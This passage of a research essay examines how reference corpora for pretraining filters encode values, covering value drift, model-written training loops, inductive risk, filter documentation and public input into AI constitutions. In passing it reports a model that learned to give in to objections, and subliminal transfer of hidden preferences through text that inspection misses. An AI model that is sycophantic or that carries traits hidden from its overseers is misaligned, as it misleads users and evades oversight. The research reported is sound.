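The developer is right that a small number of clear examples can override a large amount of earlier training text, at least in the crew-assignment task. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that demonstrations also quickly change a model's stance on political questions. When they trained a small Llama base model on conversations between people and ChatGPT, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. A different set of demonstrations left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 15 points. OpenAI also has evidence for reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and report improvements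 on dozens of tests, including in areas the training hadn't covered.

To correct a model's values in later training, a developer has to know which ones need correcting. Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training on UltraFeedback usually changed a model's stances much less than demonstrations had, although one method raised support for climate action by 27 points. They attribute the small changes to the fact that the preferred and rejected answers in each pair took nearly the same positions. When they built pairs that differed clearly in values, preference training did shift the model's stances.

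More safety training doesn't necessarily help either. Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in their demonstrations from 0 to 60 percent. Increasing the share improved resistance to jailbreaks but hardly changed the models' choices in moral dilemmas, and the models that had seen the comments from the start still did better.

Earlier documents can determine what a model learns from later, ambiguous examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama base model on documents that explained a taste for certain cheeses. One copy's documents attributed the taste to the cheeses' low price, and the other's to their link to America. Both copies were then trained on the same demonstrations of cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first preferred affordable things in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American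 political positions. In another test, training a Qwen model on explanatory documents and then on demonstrations cut its harmful actions from 54 to 7 percent. Demonstrations that included written reasoning, without the documents, cut them to 14 percent. The advantage of adding the documents nearly vanished when the model was trained on enough of the demonstrations with reasoning.

Earlier preferences therefore tend to remain unless later training gives a clear signal against them. This is a problem for developers who use a likeness filter, because it can introduce unstated preferences, such as one for encyclopedic prose or against personal advice, that nobody is likely to write demonstrations to counter. No one yet knows whether such preferences affect an assistant's behaviour at all, because these experiments used documents written to convey particular values, which is a much stronger treatment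 than changing the reference corpus.

### Models that choose examples for their successors

Other models now produce much of the material used to select or correct a model's behaviour, including OpenHermes, the grades behind FineWeb-Edu and the demonstrations for PARED. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude draft and review the prompts for one training set, then rewrite the answers to fit its constitution. A model trained on such material may then write, grade or judge the material for the next model.

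Researchers have measured several parts of this loop. Olmo 3, for example, picked up a habit of giving in to objections from the Qwen answers it was trained to prefer. Kutasov and colleagues found that without Claude's final rewriting of the answers, the trained model misbehaved in 19 percent of tests instead of about 1 percent.

Preferences can also pass from one model to another through text that doesn't mention them, an effect called subliminal learning. In the original demonstration, a model instructed to love cats wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on the numbers became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the second model may also pick up related traits. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) found the effect in ordinary prose. When a model with a favourite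 animal faithfully paraphrased unrelated text, training another model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. This happened even when the text expressed dislike of the animal, so reading the exemplars wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Researchers still disagree about how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method of further training that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of weights added to the model. If that is right, the finding may not carry over to pretraining. The finding also doesn't apply directly to a model that only grades pages, because the pages are still in their human authors' words and the grader can influence the next model only through which pages it keeps.

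The choice of grader may matter, but comparisons don't always isolate its effect. *TBDFiltering* (2026) used FineWeb-Edu's grading instructions with a new way of selecting pages and got better results than the original filter. The two filters used different models as graders, so *TBDFiltering* calls the comparison inconclusive.

The loop can also distort the tests developers use to check their work. *Preference Leakage* (2025) is named for the inflated scores a judge model gives to a model trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. A developer who uses the same family of models to write the exemplars and judge the results could mistake similarity to the judge for quality.

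It is conjecture that preferences build up over many generations. Suppose a preference has strength bₙ in generation n, the next model inherits a fraction λ of it, and each round of training adds a fixed amount e:

bₙ₊₁ = λbₙ + e

If λ is 0.5 and e is 1, the preference levels off at 2, but if λ is 1 or more, it keeps growing. Preference training can exaggerate a small contrast, as it did with the bold headings, so a λ above 1 is possible in principle. But human-written text, new exemplars and deliberate correction all lower λ. None of these experiments has tracked a preference through successive rounds in which each model selects the pretraining data for the next, so they can't establish whether λ is closer to 0.1 or to 1.

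## What a set of examples specifies and what it leaves open

Developers who filter text with a reference corpus seldom describe themselves as deciding what a model should value. The argument that they do so anyway has five steps:

1. A developer has to select training material somehow.
2. The developer could have used a different exemplar set.
3. Different exemplar sets favour different people's writing or different conduct.
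4. Facts alone can't settle which exemplar set to use.
5. By choosing one, the developer therefore specifies values.

Mohri and colleagues give some reason to doubt that selection is unavoidable. If unfiltered text eventually outperforms filtered text, as they project, a developer with enough computing power could train without a filter and so avoid selecting text by its likeness to examples. According to a forecast they cite, training runs will reach a tenth of the necessary computing power by 2030. Training on everything would still be a choice, because the model would learn from advice, news and spam in whatever proportions the crawl contained. Mohri and colleagues also needed reference texts to define better performance. Their main measure was how well a model predicted three datasets, including FineWeb-Edu and a collection written by a language model.

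Alternative exemplar sets clearly exist, since DataComp-LM tested four side by side. There is also good evidence that different sets favour different people's writing. Switching from Wikipedia to Reddit links, for example, selects programmers' pages in place of opera singers'. With reward models, the choice also affects conduct, and PARED's separate demonstrations for adults and children were meant to have that effect. The claim that facts can't settle the choice needs more argument.

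### Inductive risk

A developer who tests several exemplar sets and keeps the best one relies on facts, but only after choosing the tests and their weights. Philosophers of science make a more general argument from inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

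A quality filter involves a similar decision about every page. Suppose a page has probability p of being worth learning from. Let K be the cost of keeping a bad page and L the cost of losing a good one. Keeping the page has an expected cost of (1 − p)K, and discarding it has an expected cost of pL, so the developer should keep it when

p > K / (K + L)

If keeping a bad page does as much harm (K) as discarding a good one (L), the cutoff for p, the probability that a page is good, is 0.5. If it does nine times as much harm, the cutoff is 0.9. Evidence about the page can at best establish p. The sizes of K and L depend partly on whose losses count, because a worse model harms the developer, while some of the harm from discarding a good page falls on people whose concerns the model never reads about. Developers don't usually calculate cutoffs this way, but any cutoff on p implies a judgment about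 the ratio of K to L.

Some critics replied that scientists need only report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Rudner answered that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics found faults in Rudner's argument, but defends a revised version for scientists who advise governments. The critics' reply is less available to developers, because even if they published a score for every page and no cutoff, somebody would still have to decide which pages to train on.

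Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to earlier stages of research, including the classification of data. Her main example is a set of liver slides from rats dosed with dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a tumour count in 1978. A pathologist recounted the tumours for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven pathologists recounted them in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three counts of the same slides differed. The seven pathologists couldn't agree among themselves and resorted to majority votes. Regulation may be too weak if pathologists class borderline growths as harmless, or too strict if they class them as cancer. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 count.

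People who grade web pages also have to choose which way to err on borderline cases. But the consequences of a mistake are much harder to trace for a web page than for a tumour, so considering inductive risk helps developers less with that choice.

### Quality as something to measure

Some disagreements about filters are factual, and measurement theory helps separate them from disagreements about values. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows two terms from the social sciences. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness. Its operationalisation is the procedure for measuring it, such as tracking pupils' test scores. Text quality is a construct, and likeness to a reference corpus is one operationalisation of it.

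Construct validity is how well the procedure captures the construct. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and describe several kinds of evidence for it. The table uses four of these kinds to assess the GPT-3 filter and its copies.

| Kind of validity | What it requires | Evidence on the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The score covers what people mean by quality | OpenAI never defined quality |
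| Convergent | The score agrees with other measures of quality | Its correlation with examiners' essay grades was 0.12 |
| Discriminant | The score doesn't measure something else | Essay question and grade explained 71 percent of the variation in essay scores, and the question had much larger effects |
| Predictive | The score predicts related outcomes | OpenAI reported gains, but a similar exemplar set did slightly worse than no classifier in DataComp-LM |

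The figures on essays come from Gururangan and colleagues, who would not treat examiners' grades as the true measure of quality either. On this evidence, the filter is a poor measure of writing ability. A developer could reply that the filter was never meant to measure writing ability, but that answer is fair only if the developer states what it was meant to measure.

Jacobs and Wallach discuss a medical case with a clear goal. American health systems wanted to give extra care to the patients with the greatest needs, and used predicted costs to find them. Black patients had cost less than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care. In one system, only 18 percent of the selected patients were Black. Researchers could show that cost was a bad measure because the programme already had a stated goal of helping the neediest patients.

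People don't agree on what makes text good. An encyclopedia editor and someone looking for advice about a divorce could have all the same facts and still rank two pages differently. Facts can therefore settle whether a filter measures what its makers say they want, but not what they should want. Jacobs and Wallach call such disputes debates about values, and want people to conduct them openly instead of hiding them in mathematics. Nait Saada and colleagues suggest a possible "optimization-driven definition" of quality, based on what data does for training. That would be much more precise, but a developer would still have to decide what to optimise.

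### Influencing values and specifying them

The final inference is the weakest step. It needs a further premise, that the choice fixes what the AI system is to treat as better. The first four steps apply equally to a company's decision about where to build a data centre. The company has to build somewhere, other sites were available, each site favours a different town, and facts alone can't settle which town deserves the jobs, but the decision doesn't specify any model's values.

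With reward models and preference datasets, the scoring standard shapes what the assistant treats as better, because training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In pretraining, a reference corpus determines which text the filter scores higher, and so what the base model learns to predict. No experiment has yet shown that changing the reference corpus alone changes what the finished assistant treats as better. A developer who chooses a reference corpus for a pretraining filter has therefore specified a standard for choosing text, but the assistant may not share that standard.

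A developer could also object that specifying something requires intending it. A family that moves to Glasgow influences its children's accents but doesn't specify them. Gururangan and colleagues themselves call the filter's higher scores for text from wealthy, urban places an "unintended consequence".

Developers who call Wikipedia high quality and discard pages unlike it do intend the main effect, which is that the model learns from text like Wikipedia. They presumably didn't intend for rural students' writing to score lower. In ordinary software this would be a bug, a departure from the written specification. But if the example set is the developer's only statement of what good text is, there is nothing else to check the filter against, so the developer can't show that the low scores are a mistake.

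Lack of intention doesn't remove responsibility either. Rudner warned against making value decisions "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly". Douglas notes that researchers often take their threshold for statistical significance from their field's tradition or a software package, and argues that scientists are responsible for the predictable consequences of their errors. In 2020, OpenAI could say that nobody had measured the filter's effect on school newspapers, but a developer who copies the filter now can't, because its effects are public. Calling those effects "influence" is a weak excuse for keeping the exemplar set, though the word is right for effects that nobody could have foreseen.

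### Is the charge empty?

Rudner argued that science involves values because scientists must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. He thought it was too weak to argue that science involves values because people choose to do it, choose which problems to study and have personal biases. His narrower argument avoids the objection that if every technical choice involves values, accusing a developer of specifying values seems uninformative. On his account, some choices matter much more than others. Deleting pages of random characters risks losing almost nothing that anyone values, while discarding nine tenths of a clean crawl could lose a great deal.

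Douglas adds that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but they can't replace evidence. By the same reasoning, a developer may set a lenient cutoff because losing personal advice would be bad for users, but may not claim that advice pages raise test scores just because that would be convenient.

### Ten encyclopedia articles

A developer who accepts responsibility for an exemplar set may still not know what it specifies. Suppose the developer admires ten encyclopedia articles that are all neutral, formal, well cited, long and about history. A rule for good text could require one or more of these five traits, which gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible rules, and the ten articles satisfy all of them. Adding a thousand more articles with the same five traits wouldn't rule out any of these rules.

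A different kind of example would narrow down the 31 rules. Suppose the developer also says that a forum post about plumbing is good, and the post is short and chatty but neutral and well cited. Only three rules accept it: the one that requires neutrality, the one that requires citations and the one that requires both. The other 28 rules reject the post, so they are wrong.

A classifier trained on the ten articles learns without the developer's judgment of the plumbing post. It learns to tell the articles apart from web pages that mostly lack all five traits, so any of the five can help. Word counts capture formal style and historical vocabulary easily but neutrality poorly. The score could therefore depend mostly on subject and style, even if the developer chose the articles for their neutrality. Something similar happened with the school newspapers, where topic, pronouns and length explained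 34 percent of the variation in the scores of opinion pieces.

Demonstrations can also fit more than one explanation. The cheese demonstrations in Anthropic's experiment fitted a preference for affordable things and a preference for American things equally well. The researchers point out that the demonstrations also fit a model that likes certain cheeses and has no wider values.

### What written principles leave open

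A principle such as "prefer neutral text" at least names the trait, but it doesn't settle how neutral a text has to be or what to do when neutrality conflicts with something else. For *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that put the principles in developers' published guidelines into conflict with each other. They found thousands of cases in which the guidelines contradicted themselves or allowed more than one reading.

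Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much a list of principles leaves to whoever applies it. They had a language model read people's choices between pairs of answers and propose principles to explain them. A model that used the list to make an overall judgment of each new pair predicted people's choices correctly 64.5 percent of the time. A simple majority vote among the principles agreed with that model on only 73 percent of pairs. Rewriting the vaguer principles raised agreement to 78 percent.

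Different models also applied the same principle differently, so the principles didn't determine the choices. The models agreed about 73 percent of the time on which answer a principle favoured, compared with 81 percent when one model repeated the task. The choices didn't determine the principles either, since quite different lists of principles predicted people's choices about equally well.

### The case for examples

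Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that abstract principles need concrete examples. They wanted models to answer as a particular group would, such as Nigerians or Republicans, without asking people to label the examples. Their method starts with random labels on a set of survey questions or answers, then changes them step by step, looking for labels that a base model can each predict from the others. They put the labelled examples into an assistant model's prompt and tested the model on new items. The table compares these inferred labels with correct ones for Llama 3.1 70B.

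| Test | Inferred labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions in 13 countries | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| Opinions of US political groups | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Preferred style of answer | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| Written answers on politics, scored out of 5 | 4.29 | 4.44 |

Both kinds of example worked better than a prompt that only named or described the group. To find out why, the researchers scrambled some of the inferred labels to make a set that was just as accurate but less consistent. On the two opinion surveys, the consistent labels did about 8 points better. Consistent examples may fit fewer possible rules. But consistency isn't enough to identify the right rule, because the ten encyclopedia articles are perfectly consistent and still fit 31 rules.

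The method worked less well for some groups. Nigeria, Russia and US political independents showed no significant gain, and Brazil's results got worse. For Nigeria, supplying the true answers to four questions the model was least certain about raised accuracy by more than 30 points, to 70 percent. With answers to four randomly chosen questions, accuracy was only 42 percent. A few well-chosen examples can evidently improve accuracy more than the same number picked at random.

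The study is weaker support for the claim about principles, because Mahbub and colleagues compared examples with a bare description of the group, not with a written account of its values. A paragraph on Nigerian attitudes to religion and government might have worked as well as the examples.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that the wording of a list of principles is a poor guide to how training on one will affect the rest. They trained copies of four base models on 49 values, one value at a time, and measured how each copy's behaviour changed on 66 values. The similarity between two values' written descriptions had almost no correlation (0.05) with how far training on one affected the other. Comparing example answers predicted this effect better, and comparing the models' internal activity on such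 examples raised the correlation to 0.45.

### The case for principles

Other results favour principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a test of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with feedback based on written principles. A model trained with a single principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity, detected harmful content better than one trained on human preferences. More specific principles gave better control over particular traits. But Mahbub and colleagues point out that Constitutional AI uses a few worked examples to show how to apply its principles.

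*Reflect* (2026) describes a method that needs no training. A model answers with the principles in its prompt, checks the answer against them, then criticises and revises it. The resulting answers followed the principles better than answers from ordinary prompting with a few examples, and the method was especially good at preventing rare but serious violations. Some of the gain may come from the chance to revise, which would probably also help a model working from examples.

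A principle names the trait that matters, so people can argue about it and apply it to texts outside the set. An example shows how much of the trait is enough and what is worth giving up for it, as when a doctor's letter to a frightened patient leaves out a statistic. Few people could state that judgment as a rule or infer the rule from one letter. A note from the developer saying that the ten encyclopedia articles were included only for their neutrality would rule out 30 of the 31 rules, but the articles would still be needed to show what the developer means by "neutral".

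## Documenting a reference corpus and testing its effects

A developer could attach a short note to a reference corpus on who chose it and for which traits. Researchers have had templates for documenting data since 2018, but those templates are meant for the text in a dataset. Developers can use a reference corpus to select that text without including the corpus in the dataset.

### Datasheets and data statements

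*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes that every dataset come with a datasheet. The idea is from electronics, where even the simplest component has a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The template has more than fifty questions in seven groups, covering why the makers created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned or labelled it, what uses it suits, how they distribute it and who maintains it. The researchers refined the questions for about a year, partly with product teams at two large technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were in a separate section, so the researchers spread those questions among the practical ones.

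The same year, Bender and Friedman's *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* proposed a template for documenting language data, modelled on the standard information that researchers in psychology and medicine report about the people they study. Dataset makers who use it describe the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social position of the people who produced the text and of those who labelled it. They also explain which texts they included and what they were trying to achieve. Bender and Friedman point out that people seldom discuss the curator, who selects the data, but their template has no section for curators and mentions curators' backgrounds only as an example of "other" information.

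A revised version comes closer to covering a quality filter. In *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major (2021) ask anyone who selects a dataset from a larger collection to list and justify each filter. They also ask dataset makers to state explicitly what they don't know. If a model wrote all the text, they ask about the people whose writing trained that model, where this information exists.

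None of these templates has a question about examples that serve only to score other data, so a developer can complete one honestly without naming those examples. Li and colleagues answered 59 questions in the datasheet for DataComp-LM. They mention a fastText classifier for quality filtering and refer readers to the main paper for details, but they don't name OpenHermes or ELI5. A separate datasheet for ELI5 wouldn't solve the problem, because it would describe a forum but not the decision to use it as a standard.

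Existing documentation templates wouldn't need much rewriting to cover reference corpora. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes extra security questions for datasheets and concludes that a few are enough, since the existing questions already cover part of the subject. For a reference corpus, a few questions about the exemplars, the background set and the cutoff would probably be enough too.

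### What developers disclose

Chalkidis checked how well the public documents of six model families answered ten questions, including who had set the objectives, how the company had hired its annotators and whether it had filtered their preferences. He graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (a complete account). Only early versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama earned high grades. In 2022, OpenAI reported that it had used 40 contractors, gave their ages and locations, and linked to their instructions. Chalkidis found no further information about annotators in its documents for GPT-4 and later models. Among the developers of the six families, only Anthropic published preference data.

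Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed what 55 technical reports disclosed about filtering pretraining data, mainly filtering meant to reduce harm. Most developers hadn't released the code needed to reproduce their filters. Recent reports often followed the standard templates but filled them with generic descriptions. In its report on the Gemma models, for example, Google mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content". Readers can't tell from this whether Google used exemplars. Some reports, including those for Claude, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, described no such filtering.

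Open projects do much better. Like the Olmo 3 team, Li and colleagues released their web crawl, software, models and filtered text, so outsiders can rerun the filter, but they still have to work out for themselves whose writing it discards.

### Tests of what the choice does

Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet can't prove what a dataset contains, or that a score measures what its makers intend. A developer has to run tests to check both.

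The test that takes the least work is to swap the reference corpus. The developer trains a second classifier on different exemplars, without changing the background set, features or cutoff, and lists the pages that only one of the two classifiers keeps. Suppose each keeps a tenth of the crawl and they agree on 32 percent of what they keep, which was the overlap between the top-ranked documents for two of the Apple researchers' exemplar sets. Then 3.2 percent of the crawl passes both filters and another 13.6 percent passes only one. Anyone who reads a few hundred pages from that 13.6 percent can see how the choice of exemplars affects which pages are kept.

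Both classifiers have to keep the same share of pages. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's comparison, the OpenWebText filter was stricter with every group than the Wikipedia filter, so the results mix the effects of the exemplars and the cutoff. Comparing equal shares of pages ranked by each filter's scores, as *AboutMe* did, avoids this problem. A developer should also retrain the original classifier on a fresh sample of the same exemplars, because some pages near the cutoff will cross it by chance.

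A simple classifier runs on ordinary processors, so a swap test on a million pages probably takes a day at most. The test can't show which exemplar set is better, and it can't detect a preference that both sets share, such as the low scores that home inspectors received from every classifier in *AboutMe*.

A developer who wants to know whose writing a filter discards can run it on texts by authors whose backgrounds are known. Finding these texts takes the most work. *AboutMe* searched 24 snapshots of Common Crawl for them and used 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to teach a program how people state their occupations. Its country labels were right about 91 percent of the time. The dataset has been released, so other developers can now test a filter with little work beyond scoring the pages.

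Detecting a small gap between groups requires a large sample. If a filter keeps 10 percent of one group's pages and 8 percent of another's, a developer needs about 3,200 pages from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a gap between 10 and 5.7 percent takes only about 600 pages from each group. This test doesn't show why a gap exists, and it misses people who don't publish online.

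A developer can isolate style by having a model rewrite pages, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did, and adding a second style as a control. Pages in Li and colleagues' crawl average about 1,300 tokens, so rewriting 100,000 pages in two styles would mean reading about 270 million tokens and writing as many. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, this would cost roughly $530, and paying people to check a sample for altered facts could easily cost more. The test doesn't measure whether a filter prefers some subjects over others, and its results depend on the quality of the rewriting.

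These tests examine only the data, so a developer who wants to learn whether the choice of exemplar set changes a model has to train several models. Li and colleagues published the training time for each of their model sizes in hours on an H100, an Nvidia chip. They also measured how closely smaller models' test scores tracked those of the 6.9-billion-parameter model across ten ways of choosing data. The table uses their figures to estimate the computing time needed to compare two exemplar sets, with three training runs for each.

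| Parameters | H100 hours per run | H100 hours for six runs | Correlation with the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 26 | 156 | 0.84 |
| 1.4 billion | 240 | 1,440 | 0.96 |
| 2.8 billion | 740 | 4,440 | 0.98 |
| 6.9 billion | 3,700 | 22,200 | – |

The DataComp-LM team estimates that the whole project took about 1.2 million H100 hours, so six runs at 1.4 billion parameters would have added about 0.1 percent. But the correlations apply to test scores, and a small model may be a poor guide to how a large one handles a dialect or a moral question. Giving every model the same later training would take more compute, but without it the developer learns only about base models.

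Li and colleagues tested their finished model for bias and toxicity, but compared it with Llama and Mistral models that differ from it in much more than filtering. Their model was worse at recognising toxic comments than all three others, which may or may not have been related to the exemplars. Running the same tests on the models they had already trained with Wikipedia and OpenWebText2 as exemplars would have been far more informative.

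### A record for one filter

A record of a filter should fit on a page. The draft below documents the DataComp-LM filter using facts from Li and colleagues, except for one entry from Wettig and colleagues.

| Entry | Public facts | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Choose web text for pretraining, judged by tests that mostly measure language understanding | What the filter should do for abilities outside the tests |
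| Exemplars and their source | About 100,000 samples from OpenHermes 2.5 and as many question-and-answer pairs from Reddit's ELI5 forum | Who the Reddit writers and voters were |
| Who chose them and why | The research team, which wanted high-quality instructions and answers on many topics | What "high-quality" meant, apart from test scores |
| Alternatives tried | Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and a mixture like GPT-3's | Effects of each set on anything but test scores |
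| Background set | About 200,000 random pages from an earlier copy of the rule-cleaned crawl | Results with a different background set |
| Features | Single words and pairs of neighbouring words (adding pairs raised the 22-test average from 40.0 to 41.0) | Which words and pairs count most |
| Cutoff | Top 10 percent, after trials at 15 and 20 percent | How many pages of each kind fall just below it |
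| Groups and genres most affected | Larger shares of science, health, history and politics | Authors' social groups, which the datasheet doesn't identify |
| Known failures | Models relatively weak at code and mathematics | Examples of good pages that the filter discards |
| Date of review | None (the data came out in June 2024) | A planned date |

Most of these facts were already public, but a reader has to collect them from the main text and the appendices. For example, someone rebuilding the filter from the main text alone could easily miss that Li and colleagues extracted the background set's text with a program that removes more menus and copyright notices than the one they used for the crawl. They suspect this helped, because a classifier might otherwise learn to recognise the menus.

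The gaps are mostly about people and consequences other than test scores. The makers could fill several of them with little work. They could list the most heavily weighted words in their existing classifier, and run it on the *AboutMe* websites to fill in part of the entry on groups.

### Objections to disclosure

People can use a published filter to learn how to write pages that pass it. The rewriting experiment shows that this could work, but not that website owners are doing it. Nobody could have gamed the DataComp-LM filter to get into the original corpus, because every page in its crawl dates from before 2023 and the filter came out in 2024.

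Later crawls are more exposed to gaming. A developer could look for it by scoring pages from the same sites before and after a filter's release. Higher scores after the release wouldn't prove gaming, because more of the web is now written by AI and may resemble the AI-written answers in OpenHermes anyway. Keeping the trained classifier private would give limited protection, since researchers built working copies of GPT-3's filter from a description. The objection is a better argument for delaying publication of the record than for keeping it secret, because a developer can collect the crawl first and publish the record afterwards, when it is too late to change the collected pages.

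The worry about trade secrets is better founded. Gebru and colleagues concede that a datasheet may expose an organisation to legal risk or reveal proprietary information. Better exemplars can raise a model's test scores, so a company that finds them has a commercial reason to keep them secret, and it may have legal reasons too. Li and colleagues note that OpenHermes contains output from OpenAI's models and that developers therefore can't use it to train new commercial models.

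Chalkidis doesn't rule out secrecy as a reason companies disclose less than they used to, but he gives more weight to their shift of attention towards reasoning and other new abilities, a lack of new methods to report, and the growing use of AI feedback in place of human feedback. Companies can also disclose a good deal without revealing their methods in full. Bender and colleagues recommend publishing a data statement even when the dataset has to stay private. The fact that a filter discards most home inspectors' pages, for example, might interest home inspectors and would help a rival very little.

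It is harder to tell whether anyone would read the record. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) notes that datasheets and model cards, a similar template for models, are popular, with more than 2,000 citations each. This is weak evidence, because researchers can cite a template without reading a completed one. The generic entries that Stranisci and Hardmeier found suggest that some developers treat the templates as a formality. Long records are also hard to write for many datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) fully documents three popular datasets, then switches to short "data briefs" because resources were too limited to do the same for many more.

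Gebru and colleagues intend datasheets partly to help the people who write them, because writing down their choices makes them think about them. They oppose automating the work for that reason. Writers can benefit even if nobody else reads the datasheet, but only if the questions are the right ones. The 59 questions in the DataComp-LM datasheet didn't lead the team to name its exemplars there. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would make datasheets compulsory in practice by keeping any training dataset without one out of an organisation's registry. That rule would ensure that datasheets get written, but researchers would still have to test whether documentation affects developers' choices. They could give one group of developers filters with one-page records and another group the same filters without them, then compare which filters each group chooses.

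## Giving affected people a say in the choice

Someone could read a full record of a filter, learn that it discards most pages like their own, and still have nobody to complain to. People can contest a decision only if they learn that it affects them, have grounds for objection that the decision-maker recognises, can reach someone with the power to change it, and get an answer with reasons. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of submissions on how people could challenge algorithmic decisions, describes similar choices for policymakers about what people can contest, who may do so, who is accountable and what kind of review follows.

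Much of the thinking on giving affected people a say concerns decisions about one person, such as a refused loan. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) cites Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, which lets people contest significant decisions that rely solely on automated processing. A quality filter is automated, but dropping a web page from the training data doesn't deprive its writer of money or a service, so Article 22 probably doesn't apply.

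### A forum whose pages a filter drops

Suppose parents of children with a rare genetic disorder run a forum where they trade advice on feeding, sleep and dealing with schools. Their posts are chatty and in the first person, and a developer's filter drops nearly all of them.

The parents are unlikely to find out. Their server logs may show that a crawler visited, but not what the filter did with the pages. The developer has already scored every page, so with little extra work it could publish a lookup tool that takes a site's address and returns the share of its pages that passed.

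They also need grounds for a complaint. They could argue that the filter measures the wrong thing because it marks down accurate advice for its style, or that a model that will answer questions from parents like them should learn from such parents. Neither complaint is about harm to one writer. Some submissions in *Conceptualising Contestability* proposed widening the grounds to cover effects on groups and the design of a system, including its training data. Several also warned that individuals would struggle to argue about such complex and opaque systems.

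The right person to contact is hard to find. If a company trains on FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face wrote the grading instructions but the company decided to use the result, so each can refer the parents to the other. The parents also need to know when the developer will next review its exemplars, because nobody will retrain a finished model over one forum, and an objection can only affect the next model.

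*Designing for Contestation* (2021), which draws lessons from administrative law, asks whether an algorithmic review would just produce the same decision. Rerunning an unchanged quality filter would, because the classifier gives a page the same score every time. A useful review has to reconsider the exemplars, the background set or the cutoff. The developer might add a few hundred of the parents' posts to the exemplars, rerun the filter, and report how many more forum pages pass, what they displace and how test scores change. The developer could still refuse to adopt the change, but the parents would know the reason and could dispute it.

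### Public input into written principles

The best-known attempts to involve the public have focused on principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 1,002 American adults helped write a constitution for a version of Anthropic's Claude. The researchers matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, casting 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates and unusable entries, leaving 275 statements.

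To choose among them, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. A program sorts participants into groups that vote alike, here two, and multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a statement:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s)

Suppose 95 percent of one group and 50 percent of another half its size agree with a statement. Overall support is 80 percent, but the consensus score is 0.475, well below the cutoff of about 0.72. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The formula protects a minority that the program recognises as a group, but it does little for one scattered across both groups. If 5 percent of each group rejects a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement scores 0.90 and is included.

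The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. The models scored almost equally on general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 percent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 percent). Some of their answers differed. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model gave evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer.

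"Everything else" included the pretraining data and the human feedback on helpfulness, so the public had no influence on either. The researchers removed a proposal that the AI should keep up with current events, because no change to the constitution could achieve it. A request to train on different web pages would have been out of scope for the same reason.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise on the Model Spec, the company's published guidelines for how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. When a model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, its rankings agreed with people's about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

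Researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. The company didn't check the final proposals with the participants. It measured agreement with the document, not how the changes affected a model. Participants judged examples, but OpenAI used the examples to revise its written principles.

### Public input into criteria and data

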